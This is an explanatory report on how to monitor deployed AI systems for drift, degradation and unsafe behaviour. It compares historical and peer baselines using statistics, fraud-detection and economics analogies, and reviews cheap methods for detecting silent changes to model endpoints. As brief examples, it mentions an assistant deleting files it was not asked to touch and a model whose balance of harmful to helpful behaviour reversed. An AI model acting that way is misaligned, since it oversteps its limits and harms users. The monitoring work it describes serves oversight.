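# Comparative versus historical baselines for monitoring deployed AI behaviour

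## What are comparative and historical baselines, and what are they meant to detect?

A baseline is a standard for judging a measurement. When a company monitors an AI system after release, a score such as "87% of test tasks solved" does not show by itself whether the system is doing worse than it should. The company could compare that score with the same system's score from last month, which is a historical baseline, or with the scores of other systems (peers) given the same tasks in the same week, which are a comparative baseline.

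The two standards can disagree. Suppose the score fell from 90% to 87% in a week when three rival systems also lost three points each. The historical baseline would show a decline, but the comparative baseline would show no change. The new batch of tasks may have been harder, or all four systems may have developed the same fault. A monitor using only the comparative baseline would miss a shared fault like this.

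### The monitored object

Monitoring a deployed model means monitoring a larger system, because nobody outside the developer's laboratory uses a model alone. The model itself is its weights, the billions of numbers that training produces. Serving software runs those weights on chips and spreads the traffic over many machines. Around that sits the harness, which includes the system prompt (standing instructions that the developer places before every conversation), the tools the model can call, the handling of memory and the default settings. Users decide what the system has to deal with. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a publication of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), names cloud servers, chips, tools and classifiers as examples of system components, and adds that the complexity of deployment environments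 leaves a great deal to monitor.

Any of these layers can change the behaviour without a change to the weights. A developer might shorten the system prompt to save money, making the answers less detailed. A faulty update to the serving software could garble one reply in fifty. If a school district buys licences, half of the requests might suddenly be homework. So even if a developer truthfully says that "the model has not changed", its behaviour may have. An outside tester has less information than the developer, because they can access only an endpoint, an address at which a provider serves a model to outside programs, and the replies rarely show which layer changed.

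Rao and colleagues point out that AI outputs are typically non-deterministic, so the same request can produce different replies. A single changed answer therefore does not show that the system has changed, and a usable baseline has to record how often a system does something over many trials.

### Variants of the two baselines

A historical baseline can be fixed, rolling or tied to the previous version. The choice matters most when a system declines slowly. If a system loses half a percentage point of accuracy every week, comparing each week with the average of the previous four shows a drop of 1.25 points in both week 10 and week 40, which is small enough to be mistaken for noise. A fixed baseline from launch week shows a drop of 10 points after twenty weeks. Comparing each release only with the one before has the same weakness as a rolling baseline, because ten small losses can pass ten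 separate checks.

Fixed records become less representative over time, as users and their requests come to differ from those of launch week. Bank fraud detection has the same problem. *Statistical Fraud Detection* (Bolton and Hand, 2002) observes that honest customers also change their habits, so a bank has to update its model of normal behaviour or accept spurious alarms. The paper passes on a suggestion from work on telephone fraud to leave very suspicious observations out of the update. Without some such rule, a rolling baseline gradually comes to include misbehaviour as normal and stops detecting it.

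Comparative baselines differ in how much the peer has in common with the monitored system. A closer peer leaves fewer innocent explanations for a gap, but it also shares more faults with the monitored system, and shared faults produce no gap. A rival developer's model may share little beyond the test and the week of testing. The same model at another provider should have the same weights, so a gap between the two points to the serving software, hardware or settings. Copies within one fleet share the weights and usually the harness, so comparing them can reveal a single faulty copy but not a bad update sent to every copy.

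A frozen reference is a peer model whose weights and settings the tester keeps fixed. Like any peer, it is re-tested alongside the monitored system, but because the model hasn't changed, any change in its score comes from the test, the judge or the surrounding infrastructure.

### What a monitor is looking for

*Drift* is any change in behaviour over time, good or bad, as when a coding assistant begins to write longer comments. *Degradation* is drift that makes the system worse at its task, as when an assistant that used to solve 90 of 100 test problems now solves 85. *Unsafe behaviour* is behaviour that causes harm or oversteps the limits set for the system, such as deleting files the assistant was not asked to touch. It can occur without drift. If the assistant has deleted such files since its first day, the fault is part of the historical baseline, and comparing the assistant with its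 past behaviour will not detect it.

A *common shock* shifts the measurements of all systems at once. The usual example is a judge, often itself an AI model, that marks answers more strictly after an update. A *system-specific change* affects one system but not its peers, like the garbled replies that followed one provider's faulty software update.

A monitor's *false-alarm rate* is how often it reports a change when there is none, and its *power* is the probability that it detects a change of a given size. Suppose the coding assistant's true success rate is 90%, and the monitor raises an alarm whenever the assistant solves 84 or fewer of 100 fresh problems. If the true rate hasn't changed, the alarm will still go off in about 4% of tests. If the true rate has fallen to 85%, the alarm will go off in only about 43% of tests, so the monitor misses a five-point drop more often than it detects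 one. With 1,000 problems and the same false-alarm rate, it would detect nearly every such drop.

Even a low false-alarm rate can overwhelm the people who must investigate the alarms. Bolton and Hand give the example of a detector that correctly classifies 99% of legitimate records and 99% of fraudulent ones. If one record in 1,000 is fraudulent, only about 9 of every 100 flagged records are fraudulent. The same arithmetic applies to a company that checks 1,000 behaviours a day, of which one has really changed.

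### Four cases

The table sets out what each design shows in four simple situations, assuming that the tester already knows the usual gap between the system and its peers and that a stricter judge lowers every system's score by the same number of points. The tester needs to know the usual gap because a single snapshot of which system is ahead can't show which one has changed.

| What really happened | Against its own past | Against live peers | Against a frozen reference |
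|---|---|---|---|
| Only the monitored system got worse | Fall (correct) | Fall (correct) | Fall (correct) |
| All live systems got worse | Fall (correct) | No change (a miss) | Fall (correct) |
| Only the judge or the test got stricter | Fall (false alarm) | No change (correct) | No change (correct) |
| Only the peers improved | No change (correct) | Fall (false alarm) | No change (correct) |

The middle two rows are hard to tell apart because an industry-wide fault and a stricter judge both lower every live system's score. The historical design raises an alarm in both cases, which is correct only for the fault, while the comparative design stays silent in both, which is correct only for the stricter judge. Using the two designs together doesn't help here, because both cases produce the same pair of readings. It does help with the other rows. A fall against both the past and peers suggests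 a system-specific fault, while a fall against peers alone suggests that the peers have changed.

The last row also has a more harmful variant, in which the peers get worse. The monitored system then appears to improve, and if it is getting worse at the same pace, the comparison shows no change.

The frozen reference is right in every row, but this makes it look more reliable than it is. A stricter judge may penalise an old model's style more heavily than a new one's, which would break the equal-effect assumption. The reference must also stay unchanged. A laboratory can ensure this when it keeps the weights on its own machines, but a customer who rents access to a hosted model generally has to rely on the provider's assurance that the model hasn't changed.

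### Peer groups and break points in fraud detection

Banks faced this choice a quarter of a century ago when checking whether a week's spending on a card was really the owner's. Bolton and Hand explain that the expected figure can come from either the account's past behaviour or the behaviour of similar accounts. They had worked on both approaches in a 2001 paper. According to Phua, Lee and colleagues, in *A Comprehensive Survey of Data Mining-based Fraud Detection Research*, they recommended the t-statistic for both, which divides a deviation by the size of deviation that chance would ordinarily produce. It was used to score how far an account lay from the centre of its peer group and to detect large changes in spending within an account.

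Comparing an account with similar accounts is called peer group analysis. Searching for a sudden change within one account is now usually called break point analysis. Baesens (2015) covers both in turn in *Fraud Analytics Using Descriptive, Predictive, and Social Network Techniques*. The search for breaks predates 2001, and Bolton and Hand credit "break detection" to a 1997 paper by Goldberg and Senator. *Descriptive Analytics for Fraud Detection*, a chapter of the Baesens book, also allows a norm that combines the current average customer with the individual customer's past.

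Weston, Adams and colleagues (2007), in *Plastic Card Fraud Detection using Peer Group analysis*, show how the peer method runs in practice. They reduce each account's last few days to three numbers: the average amount spent, the count of transactions, and how widely the purchases spread over types of merchant. From an earlier training period they find the *k* accounts whose behaviour was most like the target's. Every midnight they compute the target's distance from that group,

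√((y − μ)ᵀ C⁻¹ (y − μ)),

where *y* holds the target's three numbers, μ is the average of the peers, and *C* is their covariance matrix, which records how widely the peers scatter and how their numbers vary together. A distance above a chosen threshold marks the account as possibly fraudulent. If every cardholder spends more in December, μ rises along with *y* and no alarm follows. But the method still depends on history, because past similarity is what qualifies an account as a peer.

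Some accounts have no good peers, so Weston and colleagues measure how closely a peer group has followed its target over time. They accept that the method will not suit every account. Fraudulent accounts within a peer group can also widen the group's spread so much that a deviant target looks ordinary (masking), or shift its average so far that an honest target looks deviant (swamping). To reduce both problems, Weston and colleagues use only the 75% of accounts that have strayed least from their own peer groups on any given day.

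That remedy transfers poorly to AI. A bank has a great many accounts to compare, but someone monitoring a leading language model may have only four serious rivals to compare it with, so dropping the most deviant quarter means dropping a whole company. Trimming also doesn't help when most of the peers share the fault, because a system without the fault then looks deviant.

### The state of monitoring practice

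For deployed AI there is no agreed procedure comparable to the bank's midnight check. Rao and colleagues wrote the broadest recent survey of the field for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a part of NIST, which published it in March 2026 as NIST AI 800-4. They sort monitoring into six categories:

- functionality: does the system still work as intended?
- operations: is the service steady across its infrastructure?
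- human factors: are the outputs of high quality, and is the system transparent to the people who use it?
- security: can attackers exploit or misuse it?
- compliance: does it keep to laws, standards and guidelines?
- large-scale impacts: does it promote human flourishing?

The survey places degradation and drift under functionality, where it lists gaps relevant to both comparative and historical baselines. These are the lack of systematic tools for comparing models and the question of how to establish performance baselines and thresholds for deciding when a deviation calls for action. The survey separately lists detecting degradation and drift as a barrier, which NIST's *New Report*, the agency's short summary, highlights. The only comparison tool the survey mentions at this point is LMArena, which ranks models by users' preferences. The survey adds that LMArena does this in static settings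 and that equivalent measurements of deployed systems remain under-published.

Some of the other obstacles in the survey affect one design more than the other. Long-term tracking costs money and needs extra logging, and vendors release new versions so quickly that a historical record may be out of date before it is long enough to use. Comparison across companies is difficult because much of the relevant information is proprietary and firms have little incentive to share it. Both designs are limited by a shortage of the reliable reference answers needed to tell whether an output was correct.

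This evidence is qualitative and includes no trial of one baseline against the other. Rao and colleagues drew on three workshops in April and May 2025 and on 87 papers released by June of that year, and two reviewers sorted the excerpts by theme. They report over 250 attendees, but their figures for the individual workshops (33, 26 and 157) add up to 216. The material shows what practitioners said they lacked in mid-2025. One participant asked, "Were performance baselines established?", which suggests how basic the gaps were.

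## How does each design separate a common shock from a change in one system?

A coding assistant passes 55% of its test tasks one week and 49% the next. The drop could come from a common shock, a change specific to that system, or sampling luck. A simple model of the score shows which of these explanations each baseline can rule out and how much precision it loses in doing so.

### The measurement model

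Write the score of system *i* in week *t* as

yᵢₜ = aᵢ + bᵢcₜ + dᵢₜ + eᵢₜ.

Here *a* is the system's usual level, say 55%. The common shock is *c*, and the loading *b* is how strongly this system responds to it. A shock of −3 lowers the score by three points at a loading of 1 and by six at a loading of 2. The change specific to this system is *d*, and the noise *e* is chance variation from a finite test. The tester sees only the total, *y*, and has to infer *d* from it.

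The historical design subtracts last week's score from this week's. With Δ for "this week minus last week" and system 1 as the monitored one, this leaves

Δy₁ = b₁Δc + Δd₁ + Δe₁.

The usual level has gone, but the whole common shock is still there.

The comparative design in its simplest form subtracts the peers' average score this week (marked with a bar):

y₁ − ȳ = (a₁ − ā) + (b₁ − b̄)c + (d₁ − d̄) + (e₁ − ē).

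If all loadings are equal, the shock cancels out but the standing difference in ability, a₁ − ā, remains, so the tester has to know the usual gap.

Difference in differences combines the two subtractions by asking how much the gap to the peers has changed:

Δy₁ − Δȳ = (b₁ − b̄)Δc + (Δd₁ − Δd̄) + (Δe₁ − Δē).

Suppose the peers' average fell from 60% to 56% while the assistant fell from 55% to 49%. The assistant's change from its own past is −6 points, its current gap from the peers is −7, and the difference in differences is −2. Only the difference in differences accounts for both the harder week and the assistant's usual gap from its peers, but it also cancels out any fault the assistant shares with them.

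Economists have long used this calculation where they cannot run an experiment. *Using Synthetic Controls* (Abadie, 2021) cites Card and Krueger's 1994 study of how a higher minimum wage affected fast-food jobs in New Jersey, which used neighbouring Pennsylvania as the comparison. The calculation would remove the effect of anything that affected both states equally.

### The price of a peer

Each extra score in a calculation brings its own luck with it. Let S be the variance of the noise in one system's weekly score, and T the variance of the common shock's change between the two weeks. Assume for now that every loading is 1, that the noise is independent across systems and weeks, and that the peers themselves have not changed. The variances of independent quantities add, whether one adds or subtracts the quantities, so

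- the change from the system's own past has variance T + 2S;
- the current gap to *n* peers has variance S(1 + 1/n), provided the tester already knows the usual gap exactly;
- the difference in differences has variance 2S(1 + 1/n).

The low variance of the current gap depends on knowing the usual gap, which the tester has to estimate from past measurements. If the tester has only one earlier week of measurements, the calculation becomes the difference in differences and the variance doubles.

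Peers are worth having when 2S(1 + 1/n) is smaller than T + 2S, which simplifies to

n > 2S/T.

Subtracting a single peer's change helps only if T > 2S. The weekly changes of two systems share only the shock, so their correlation is ρ = T/(T + 2S), and T > 2S is equivalent to ρ > 0.5. Below that threshold, subtracting the peer's change adds more variance from luck than it removes from the shock. If the systems never share a shock (T = 0), subtracting peers' changes doesn't help, however many peers there are.

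Suppose each system attempts its own fresh sample of 350 independent tasks a week and passes 55% of them. The noise variance S is then 0.55 × 0.45 / 350, or about 7.1 squared percentage points, which is a standard deviation of about 2.7 points. Suppose also that the change in the common shock has a standard deviation of 3 points, so its variance T is 9. Then 2S/T is about 1.6, and two peers are enough to make a comparison worthwhile. The last column of the table gives the power to detect a true fall from 55% to 45% if the tester sets the threshold so that 5% of unchanged weeks raise an alarm.

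| Statistic | Standard deviation | Power for a 10-point fall |
|---|---|---|
| Change from own past | 4.8 points | 67% |
| Difference in differences, one peer | 5.3 points | 59% |
| Difference in differences, two peers | 4.6 points | 70% |
| Difference in differences, five peers | 4.1 points | 78% |

These differences are modest. At this sample size, most of the uncertainty is sampling error, which no baseline removes. Even with unlimited peers, the standard deviation would only fall to 3.8 points, because of the noise in the monitored system's own two scores.

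Adding tasks shrinks S but leaves T unchanged, so from about 550 tasks a week, a single peer is enough to give the difference in differences a lower standard deviation than the change from the system's own past. At 3,500 tasks, the standard deviations are 1.7 and 3.2 points respectively. The historical figure can't fall below 3 points, the size of the shock, however many tasks the tester runs. With equal loadings, the comparative figure has no such floor.

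The historical monitor is more likely to raise a false alarm in weeks when a large shock affects every system. If harder tasks lower every system's score by 6 points in one week, the historical monitor in the table has a 31% chance of flagging an unchanged system, although its overall false-alarm rate is 5%. The difference in differences still has a 5% false-alarm rate in that week. A tester who doesn't account for common shocks, and sets the historical threshold from sampling noise alone, will get false alarms in about 10% of weeks instead of 5%.

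### Longer gaps between measurements

The time between measurements also matters when shocks accumulate. If a judge is strict one week and back to normal the next, T is about the same whether the measurements are a week or a year apart. If user requests become steadily more varied and unpredictable, T grows with the gap. When independent 3-point shocks accumulate over four weeks, T = 36. The change from the system's own past then has a standard deviation of 7.1 points, while the figure for one peer is still 5.3. Abadie makes a similar point about policy evaluation: studying one unit's own time series works well for large short-term effects, but other shocks interfere over the medium and long term.

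Rival developers also update their models, so this does not settle the matter for long comparisons. Let V be the variance of each peer's own change between the two measurements. The condition for peers to help becomes n > (2S + V)/T. In the one-week example, if each peer's own change is typically 4 points, the tester needs four peers instead of two. V grows over time, as T does.

A frozen reference has V = 0 by construction, and the tester can run it on as many tasks as the budget allows. One frozen reference tested on 1,750 tasks a week adds as little noise as five peers tested on 350 each, so it reaches the same 4.1 points. A larger testing budget can therefore remove part of the penalty for having only one peer.

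### How much of a peer to subtract

Difference in differences subtracts the peer's whole change, but a tester could instead subtract a fraction *w* of it. The remaining variance is then (1 + w² − 2wρ) times the variance of the historical figure. This is smallest when w = ρ, which leaves 1 − ρ² of the historical variance. In the example, ρ is 0.39, and subtracting 39% of one peer's change lowers the standard deviation to 4.4 points, compared with 4.8 for the system's own past and 5.3 for full subtraction. It also raises the power to 73%. The tester can estimate the weight by regressing the system's past weekly changes on the peer's.

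Since 1 − ρ² is below 1 for any nonzero correlation, a correctly weighted peer always helps at least a little. Economists reached this conclusion while studying how to design pay. In *Moral hazard and observability*, Holmström (1979) studied an employer who can see an employee's output, which depends on both effort and luck, but not the effort itself. He proved that a further signal improves the contract if and only if it gives information about effort that output does not. The signal can be very noisy, as long as it costs nothing to collect. In his example, a machine can break down because of a part the repairman maintains or a part outside his control, and an employer who can find out which part failed can write a better contract.

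A colleague's results can be a signal of this kind even though they don't directly show how hard the employee worked. In *Pay For Performance and Beyond*, Holmström (2016) distinguishes signals about effort from signals about luck, and puts relative evaluation in the second group. If every salesperson in a region had a bad month, one salesperson's bad month is weaker evidence of idleness. In *Moral Hazard in Teams*, Holmström (1982) argues that competition between agents is useful only for extracting information, so an employer gains nothing by comparing people who face no common uncertainty.

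Monitoring involves no pay, so the result applies by analogy, with the system-specific change in place of effort. The analogy is close because, as Holmström points out, the optimal contract has the same form as a statistician's inference about what the employee did, and pay rises and falls with the likelihood ratio.

In the 1979 paper, Holmström also notes that an informative signal may not improve contracts that are limited in advance to a narrow class. Difference in differences imposes such a limit by fixing *w* = 1, which is why a peer with a correlation of 0.39 can be informative and still make the monitor worse.

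The sign of the correlation also matters. *Should They Compete or Should They Cooperate?* (Fleckinger, Martimort and Roux, 2024) surveys the later theory using a model of two agents. When their performances are positively correlated, the best scheme rewards an agent for doing better than the other. When the correlation is negative, it rewards them for succeeding together, and when there is none, it ignores the other agent's result. Likewise, a negative ρ in the monitoring formula means adding part of the peer's change instead of subtracting it. Two endpoints that compete for the same chips could be negatively correlated if one slows down when the other speeds up.

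Nalebuff and Stiglitz add in *Prizes and incentives* that relative schemes are preferable when uncertainty about the environment is large, and that they can approach the ideal outcome as the number of contestants grows. Comparison also does better under the variance formulas when T and *n* are large. A leading AI model has few serious rivals, so *n* is seldom large.

Partial weighting leaves part of a common shock in the result, which the averages don't show. If a hard week lowers every system by 6 points, subtracting 39% of one peer's change still leaves an unchanged system about 3.7 points down. The weighted statistic is the most precise over many weeks, but a tester who has to explain one bad week may prefer full subtraction despite the extra noise.

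### Running the same tasks again

So far each system has had fresh tasks every week. A tester can instead reuse the same 350 tasks, so that an unusually hard draw in the first week is equally hard in the second. If a task's results in the two weeks have a correlation of 0.6, this reduces the noise in the change from 2S to 2S(1 − 0.6).

With T still at 9, the change from the system's own past now has a standard deviation of 3.8 points, and the difference in differences with one peer has one of 3.4. Using a single peer is now worthwhile because less chance variation obscures the common shock.

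T will seldom stay at 9 when the same tasks are re-run. If the common shocks came mainly from harder tasks, re-running removes them too, and only disturbances such as a stricter judge or slower servers remain. Suppose these have a standard deviation of 1 point. The error from using the system's own past as the baseline is then 2.6 points, and a comparison needs six peers to do better. Re-running tasks therefore helps the historical design if the shocks came mainly from task difficulty, and the comparative design if they came mainly from the judge. It also has drawbacks, since a fixed set covers only the cases somebody thought of at the start and may leak into later training data.

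Alternatively, the tester can draw new tasks each week and give every system the same ones. Chance variation in task difficulty then affects all systems together, and subtraction removes it. If two systems' results on the same task have a correlation of 0.4, comparing against one peer on shared tasks reduces the standard deviation to 4.1 points. Reaching that level took five peers when each system had its own sample. Sharing tasks requires nothing extra from the tester, and it is hard to think of a good reason for a comparative monitor not to do it.

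### Unequal loadings

So far we have assumed that a shock moves every system equally. When it doesn't, the difference-in-differences estimate contains an error of (b₁ − b̄)Δc, where b₁ is the monitored system's loading on the shock, b̄ is the average loading of its peers, and Δc is the size of the shock. Suppose the monitored system has a loading of 1.5 and its peers average 1. A shock of −6 lowers the system's score by 9 points and the peers' by 6, so the estimate is a fall of 3 points even though the system has not changed.

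Adding tasks won't reduce this error, and neither will adding peers if the average loading stays the same. If shocks go up as often as down, the error cancels over many weeks. If the tasks get harder by one point every month, the error builds up to a false decline of 6 points within a year. Over many weeks, the mismatch adds (b₁ − b̄)²T to the variance of the comparison.

Unequal loadings are likely when systems differ much in ability, because pass rates cannot exceed 100%. Suppose harder tasks lower every system's log-odds of success by 0.5. A system at 50% falls to about 38%, but one at 95% falls only to 92%. In percentage points, the weaker system's loading is about four times as large. A tester who measures in log-odds would see equal changes here, but this works only if the shock shifts every system's log-odds by the same amount.

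### Building a better-matched peer

Economists use synthetic control when peers are poorly matched to the monitored unit. The analyst looks for a weighted average of the peers that behaved like the monitored unit before the event, rather than weighting all peers equally. The weights are zero or more and sum to one, so the average stays within the range of the peers. The analyst sets the weights using only data from before the event, then uses the weighted average after the event to estimate what would have happened without it. If two peers have loadings of 1 and 2 on the common shock, for example, equal weights would match a system with a loading of 1.5.

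Abadie presents the underlying model as a generalisation of difference in differences that allows several common shocks at once, each with its own loading. For AI systems, one shock might be harder mathematics tasks and another a judge that has started scoring long answers lower. A system could be sensitive to one of these shocks but not the other.

His running example is the effect of German reunification in 1990 on income in West Germany. Even before 1990, the plain average of income in 16 other industrialised countries did not track West German income. The search gave a weight of 0.42 to Austria, 0.22 to the United States, 0.16 to Japan, 0.11 to Switzerland and 0.09 to the Netherlands, and zero to the other eleven. In the 1980s, income per head averaged $15,809 in West Germany, $15,802 in the synthetic version, $13,669 in the plain average and $14,817 in Austria, the closest single country.

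Weighting peers unequally to get a better match reduces the benefit of having many peers. The factor 1 + 1/n in the variance becomes 1 plus the sum of the squared weights. If West Germany's five comparison countries had equal and independent noise, their weighted average would be about as noisy as a plain average of 3.7 countries.

A close match to the past is also weaker evidence than it looks. When there are few earlier measurements and a lot of noise, the chosen weights can fit the system's random noise while getting its loadings wrong. *Synthetic Controls in Action* (2022) focuses on this over-fitting and shows how it biases the estimates. According to Abadie, the risk grows with the number of candidate peers and falls with the length of the earlier record, though a long record doesn't make up for a bad fit. He describes a check in which the analyst chooses weights using the first half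 of the earlier period and tests how well they predict the second half.

AI monitoring has little of the data this method needs. The West Germany study used thirty years of annual figures, while a model deployed ten weeks ago has only ten weekly scores. The method also can't match a system that responds more strongly to the shock than any of its peers. If the peers' loadings range from 0.8 to 1.2, no average of them can equal a loading of 1.5.

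Having few peers also limits the usual significance test. The analyst treats each peer in turn as the affected unit and counts how many of these placebo runs look as extreme as the real one. With *J* peers, the smallest possible p-value is 1/(J + 1), so four peers can't give a p-value below 0.2, and reaching 0.05 takes 19. A tester with a long record of quiet weeks can instead compare the latest gap with the gaps in those weeks, assuming that the quiet weeks are a fair guide to the present one.

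### How much of the past to subtract

The same reasoning applies to subtracting a system's own earlier score. Medical statisticians have known for decades that subtracting a patient's full starting value can make a comparison less precise. Suppose a trial measures two groups once before treatment and once after, and the two measurements correlate at ρ. Comparing the changes instead of the final scores multiplies the variance by 2(1 − ρ), which reduces it only if ρ exceeds 0.5. The threshold is the same for a single peer, for the same algebraic reason. Analysis of covariance (ANCOVA), which uses regression to estimate how much of the starting value to subtract, multiplies the variance of the final-score comparison by 1 − ρ².

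Frison and Pocock (1992) worked out these variances for repeated measurements in clinical trials. McKenzie (2012), in *Beyond baseline and follow-up*, brought the point to development economics, where researchers habitually used difference in differences. The ratio of the two variances is 2/(1 + ρ).

A post on the World Bank's research blog describes an effort to improve the quality of care at 200 childcare centres in Malawi, where observers scored classrooms before and after. The scores had a correlation of only 0.19 over time, so difference in differences had 68% more variance than ANCOVA. Difference in differences gave an effect of 0.45 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant (t = 1.46), while ANCOVA gave 0.58 (t = 2.6). Part of the difference between the two results came from a small imbalance between the groups at the start, but the choice of method largely determined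 what the researchers could tell the ministry.

Applying this to AI requires care, because a gap between two AI systems is usually real. Those centres were assigned to their groups at random, so a gap between the groups at the start was mostly luck, and it made sense to discount it using ANCOVA. If an assistant has always scored 10 points below its peers, and the tester expects half of that gap to close by itself, the assistant will seem to have lost 5 points every week even though it hasn't changed. It is safer to estimate each system's usual gap from many past weeks and discount only departures from it.

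Averaging over past weeks also makes the baseline less noisy. If both shocks and noise are independent from week to week, averaging eight past weeks instead of using one cuts the standard deviation by a quarter. In the example, the historical figure drops from 4.8 to 3.6 points, and the figure with five peers drops from 4.1 to 3.1. The condition on the number of peers stays the same. If shocks accumulate, older weeks predict the present less well, so the historical design gains less from including them.

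Taking more measurements after a suspected change can also help. McKenzie finds that for outcomes with low correlation over time, several follow-up rounds give more statistical power than one baseline and one follow-up with the same total sample. A single baseline and follow-up suits strongly correlated outcomes such as school test scores, as he explains in the World Bank's *Collecting more rounds of data to boost power*. The disadvantage for a safety monitor is that users remain exposed to any fault while the extra rounds are collected.

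These formulas still assume that the correlation is the same between any two rounds. *Panel Data and Experimental Design* (Burlig, Preonas and Woerman, 2019) extends them to any pattern of correlation, including correlation that fades with time. Fading correlation seems more realistic for weekly scores, and a tester who treats correlated weeks as independent will set the wrong alarm threshold.

The choice of baseline week can also produce a false decline. *Analysing controlled trials with baseline and follow up measurements* describes regression to the mean in patients, where those with low scores at the start generally improve more than those with high ones. The same effect occurs in monitoring if a company uses the best of a product's first eight weeks as its baseline. With the shocks and noise in the example, that week will on average be almost 5 points above the product's true level,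 so an unchanged product will seem to have got worse by that amount.

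## How is an AI system tested against its own past?

In 2023 Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou compared the March and June versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, two of the models behind ChatGPT, and reported large changes on several tasks. The changes affected accuracy, formatting and safety behaviour, according to *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (Leshin, Shah and colleagues, 2026). Chen, Zaharia and Zou also repeated questions to the same version to measure how often its answers differed. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) quotes rates of 2.8% and 7.0% for such differences. A difference between two versions is weak evidence of change unless it exceeds rates like these.

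Everybody knew that the March and June models were different versions. But customers often can't tell whether a model has changed, because its name stays the same. Kaplan cites a 2026 study that tested ChatGPT-5 twice under the same model name, two months apart, and found that the balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed.

Frequent benchmarking could catch such changes, but it is expensive. The DailyBench project ran a standard set of benchmarks on five models four times a day. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) reports that the project stopped after 40 days because it cost $5 a day.

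Researchers have since made progress by testing separately whether a system has changed at all and whether it has become worse or less safe. The first kind of test takes very little work, but the second takes more because somebody has to score the answers.

### Has the system changed?

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Before each token, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. Some providers return the text along with logprobs, the logarithms of the highest of these probabilities. Almost any change to the model's weights changes the logprobs slightly, even if the model still writes the same word.

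The difficulty is that logprobs also fluctuate when nothing has changed. Servers process many requests together, and the other requests in the batch affect the rounding errors, as does the chip that happens to handle the request. Chauvin and colleagues therefore compare averages, in a method they call logprob tracking:

1. Send the one-letter prompt "x", ask for a single token of output with its logprobs, and repeat this, for example ten times.
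2. Do the same at a later date.
3. Average each token's logprob within each period. If a token is missing from one reply's list, use the lowest value on that list.
4. Compute S, the average absolute difference between the two periods' figures across all *m* tokens: S = (1/m) Σ |āᵢ − b̄ᵢ|.
5. Mix the twenty replies together, split them at random into two groups of ten, and compute S again. Repeat this many times.

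The last step is a permutation test. If the model hasn't changed, the real split into "earlier" and "later" is no different from a random one. The p-value is therefore the share of random splits with an S at least as large as the real split's.

To test how small a change logprob tracking can detect, Chauvin and colleagues made 290 altered versions of five small open models by fine-tuning them, adding noise to their weights or deleting some weights. They compared methods by AUC, the probability that a method gives a higher score to a real change than to a comparison of a model with itself, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect detection. Logprob tracking reached 0.915 overall. Asking 100 multiple-choice algebra questions reached 0.878, and hourly checks at GPT-4.1's prices would cost $332 a year, compared with $0.14 for logprob tracking.

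The method detected a single step of ordinary fine-tuning, in which the model had trained on one extra conversation. But LoRA fine-tuning, which trains only a small set of added weights, was hard for every test to detect. In the smallest model, one LoRA step moved the weights about 3,000 times less than one ordinary step.

The main drawback is limited access to logprobs. Only 23% of the 710 endpoints that Chauvin and colleagues could reach through OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned them.

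Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, remove this requirement by using what they call border inputs. These are prompts for which two possible next tokens are almost exactly tied. They work because of temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model picks its next token. With two candidate tokens, the probability of the first is

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−g/T)),

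where *g* is the first token's lead in the model's raw scores and *T* is the temperature. Suppose an update raises *g* from 0 to 0.02. At a temperature of 1, *p* moves from 50% to 50.5%, and it would take a great many samples to notice. At a temperature of 0.01, it jumps from 50% to 88%. If the first token had led by 1 to begin with, the low temperature would have had the opposite effect, because the model would pick that token essentially every time both before and after the update. Chauvin and colleagues prove the general version of this: as the temperature approaches zero, the signal-to-noise ratio for a small change goes to infinity at a tie and to zero without one.

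Limited numerical precision and server fluctuations make exact ties between the most likely first tokens common enough for this test, though in theory they should almost never happen. The tester sends short prompts three times each at temperature zero and keeps those that give different first tokens. The tester then samples a handful of these prompts 50 times each as a reference. Each later check sends five of them three times each and compares the mix of answers with the reference. An unchanged model will give the same token three times in a row on one evenly tied prompt a quarter of the time, but on all five only about once in a thousand checks.

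In the fine-tuning tests, checking border inputs detected a single step of fine-tuning with an AUC of 0.87. The tester needs only the text of the replies, and hourly checks would cost about $2.20 a year at GPT-4.1's prices. The search found at least one border input on 73–78% of 131 commercial endpoints, depending on how many prompts were tried and whether models that had to reason first were included. It failed on endpoints that hide the start of the model's output.

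The Stability Monitor, which Leshin and colleagues built, looks at somewhat longer replies. It sends a fixed set of prompts 800 times in total and converts each short reply into an embedding, a list of numbers arranged so that similar replies lie close together. The result is a "fingerprint" of the endpoint. For each prompt, the monitor compares old replies X with new replies Y using the energy distance,

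2E|X − Y| − E|X − X′| − E|Y − Y′|,

where E stands for an average and the primes mark a second reply from the same period. The formula doubles the typical distance between an old and a new reply, then subtracts the typical distances within each period. If both sets come from the same distribution, the result is zero apart from sampling noise. The monitor adds up the distances over all prompts, runs a permutation test and accumulates the evidence over successive fingerprints.

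In trials on a model they hosted themselves, Leshin and colleagues changed the model family, the version, the serving software and the numerical precision, one at a time. Each change was detected by the next fingerprint. A drop in temperature from 0.7 to 0.6 took 18 fingerprints, or 14,400 requests, to detect. At GPT-4.1's prices, one fingerprint every four hours would cost about $210 a year if each request used 20 input tokens and 5 output tokens.

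| Method | Access needed | Smallest change detected | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logprob tracking | Logprobs (23% of endpoints) | One step of ordinary fine-tuning | $0.14 a year, hourly |
| Border inputs | First token of text (border inputs found on 73–78% of endpoints) | One step of ordinary fine-tuning (AUC 0.87) | $2.20 a year, hourly |
| Stability Monitor | Text | Temperature 0.7 to 0.6, after 18 fingerprints | 800 short requests per fingerprint |

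The third column doesn't rank the Stability Monitor against the other two, because nobody has run all three on the same altered models. The Stability Monitor is more convenient because the same prompts work for every endpoint and remain usable after a change, while border inputs are specific to one model and the tester may then have to find new ones.

Results from live services are harder to verify. Chauvin and colleagues tracked 189 endpoints hourly with logprobs for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes. They wrote to four of the providers. Two didn't reply, and two said they couldn't share details, though one of these said it makes changes regularly. Using border inputs, they followed 53 endpoints for 23 days and found eight lasting changes. A public changelog confirmed that one of these occurred on 29 January 2026, when Together AI redirected requests for one Mistral model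 to a different, larger model. Chauvin argues in his summary of the work, *Cheaply detecting changes in LLM APIs*, that small changes are fine as long as providers disclose them, so that users can check whether their applications still work.

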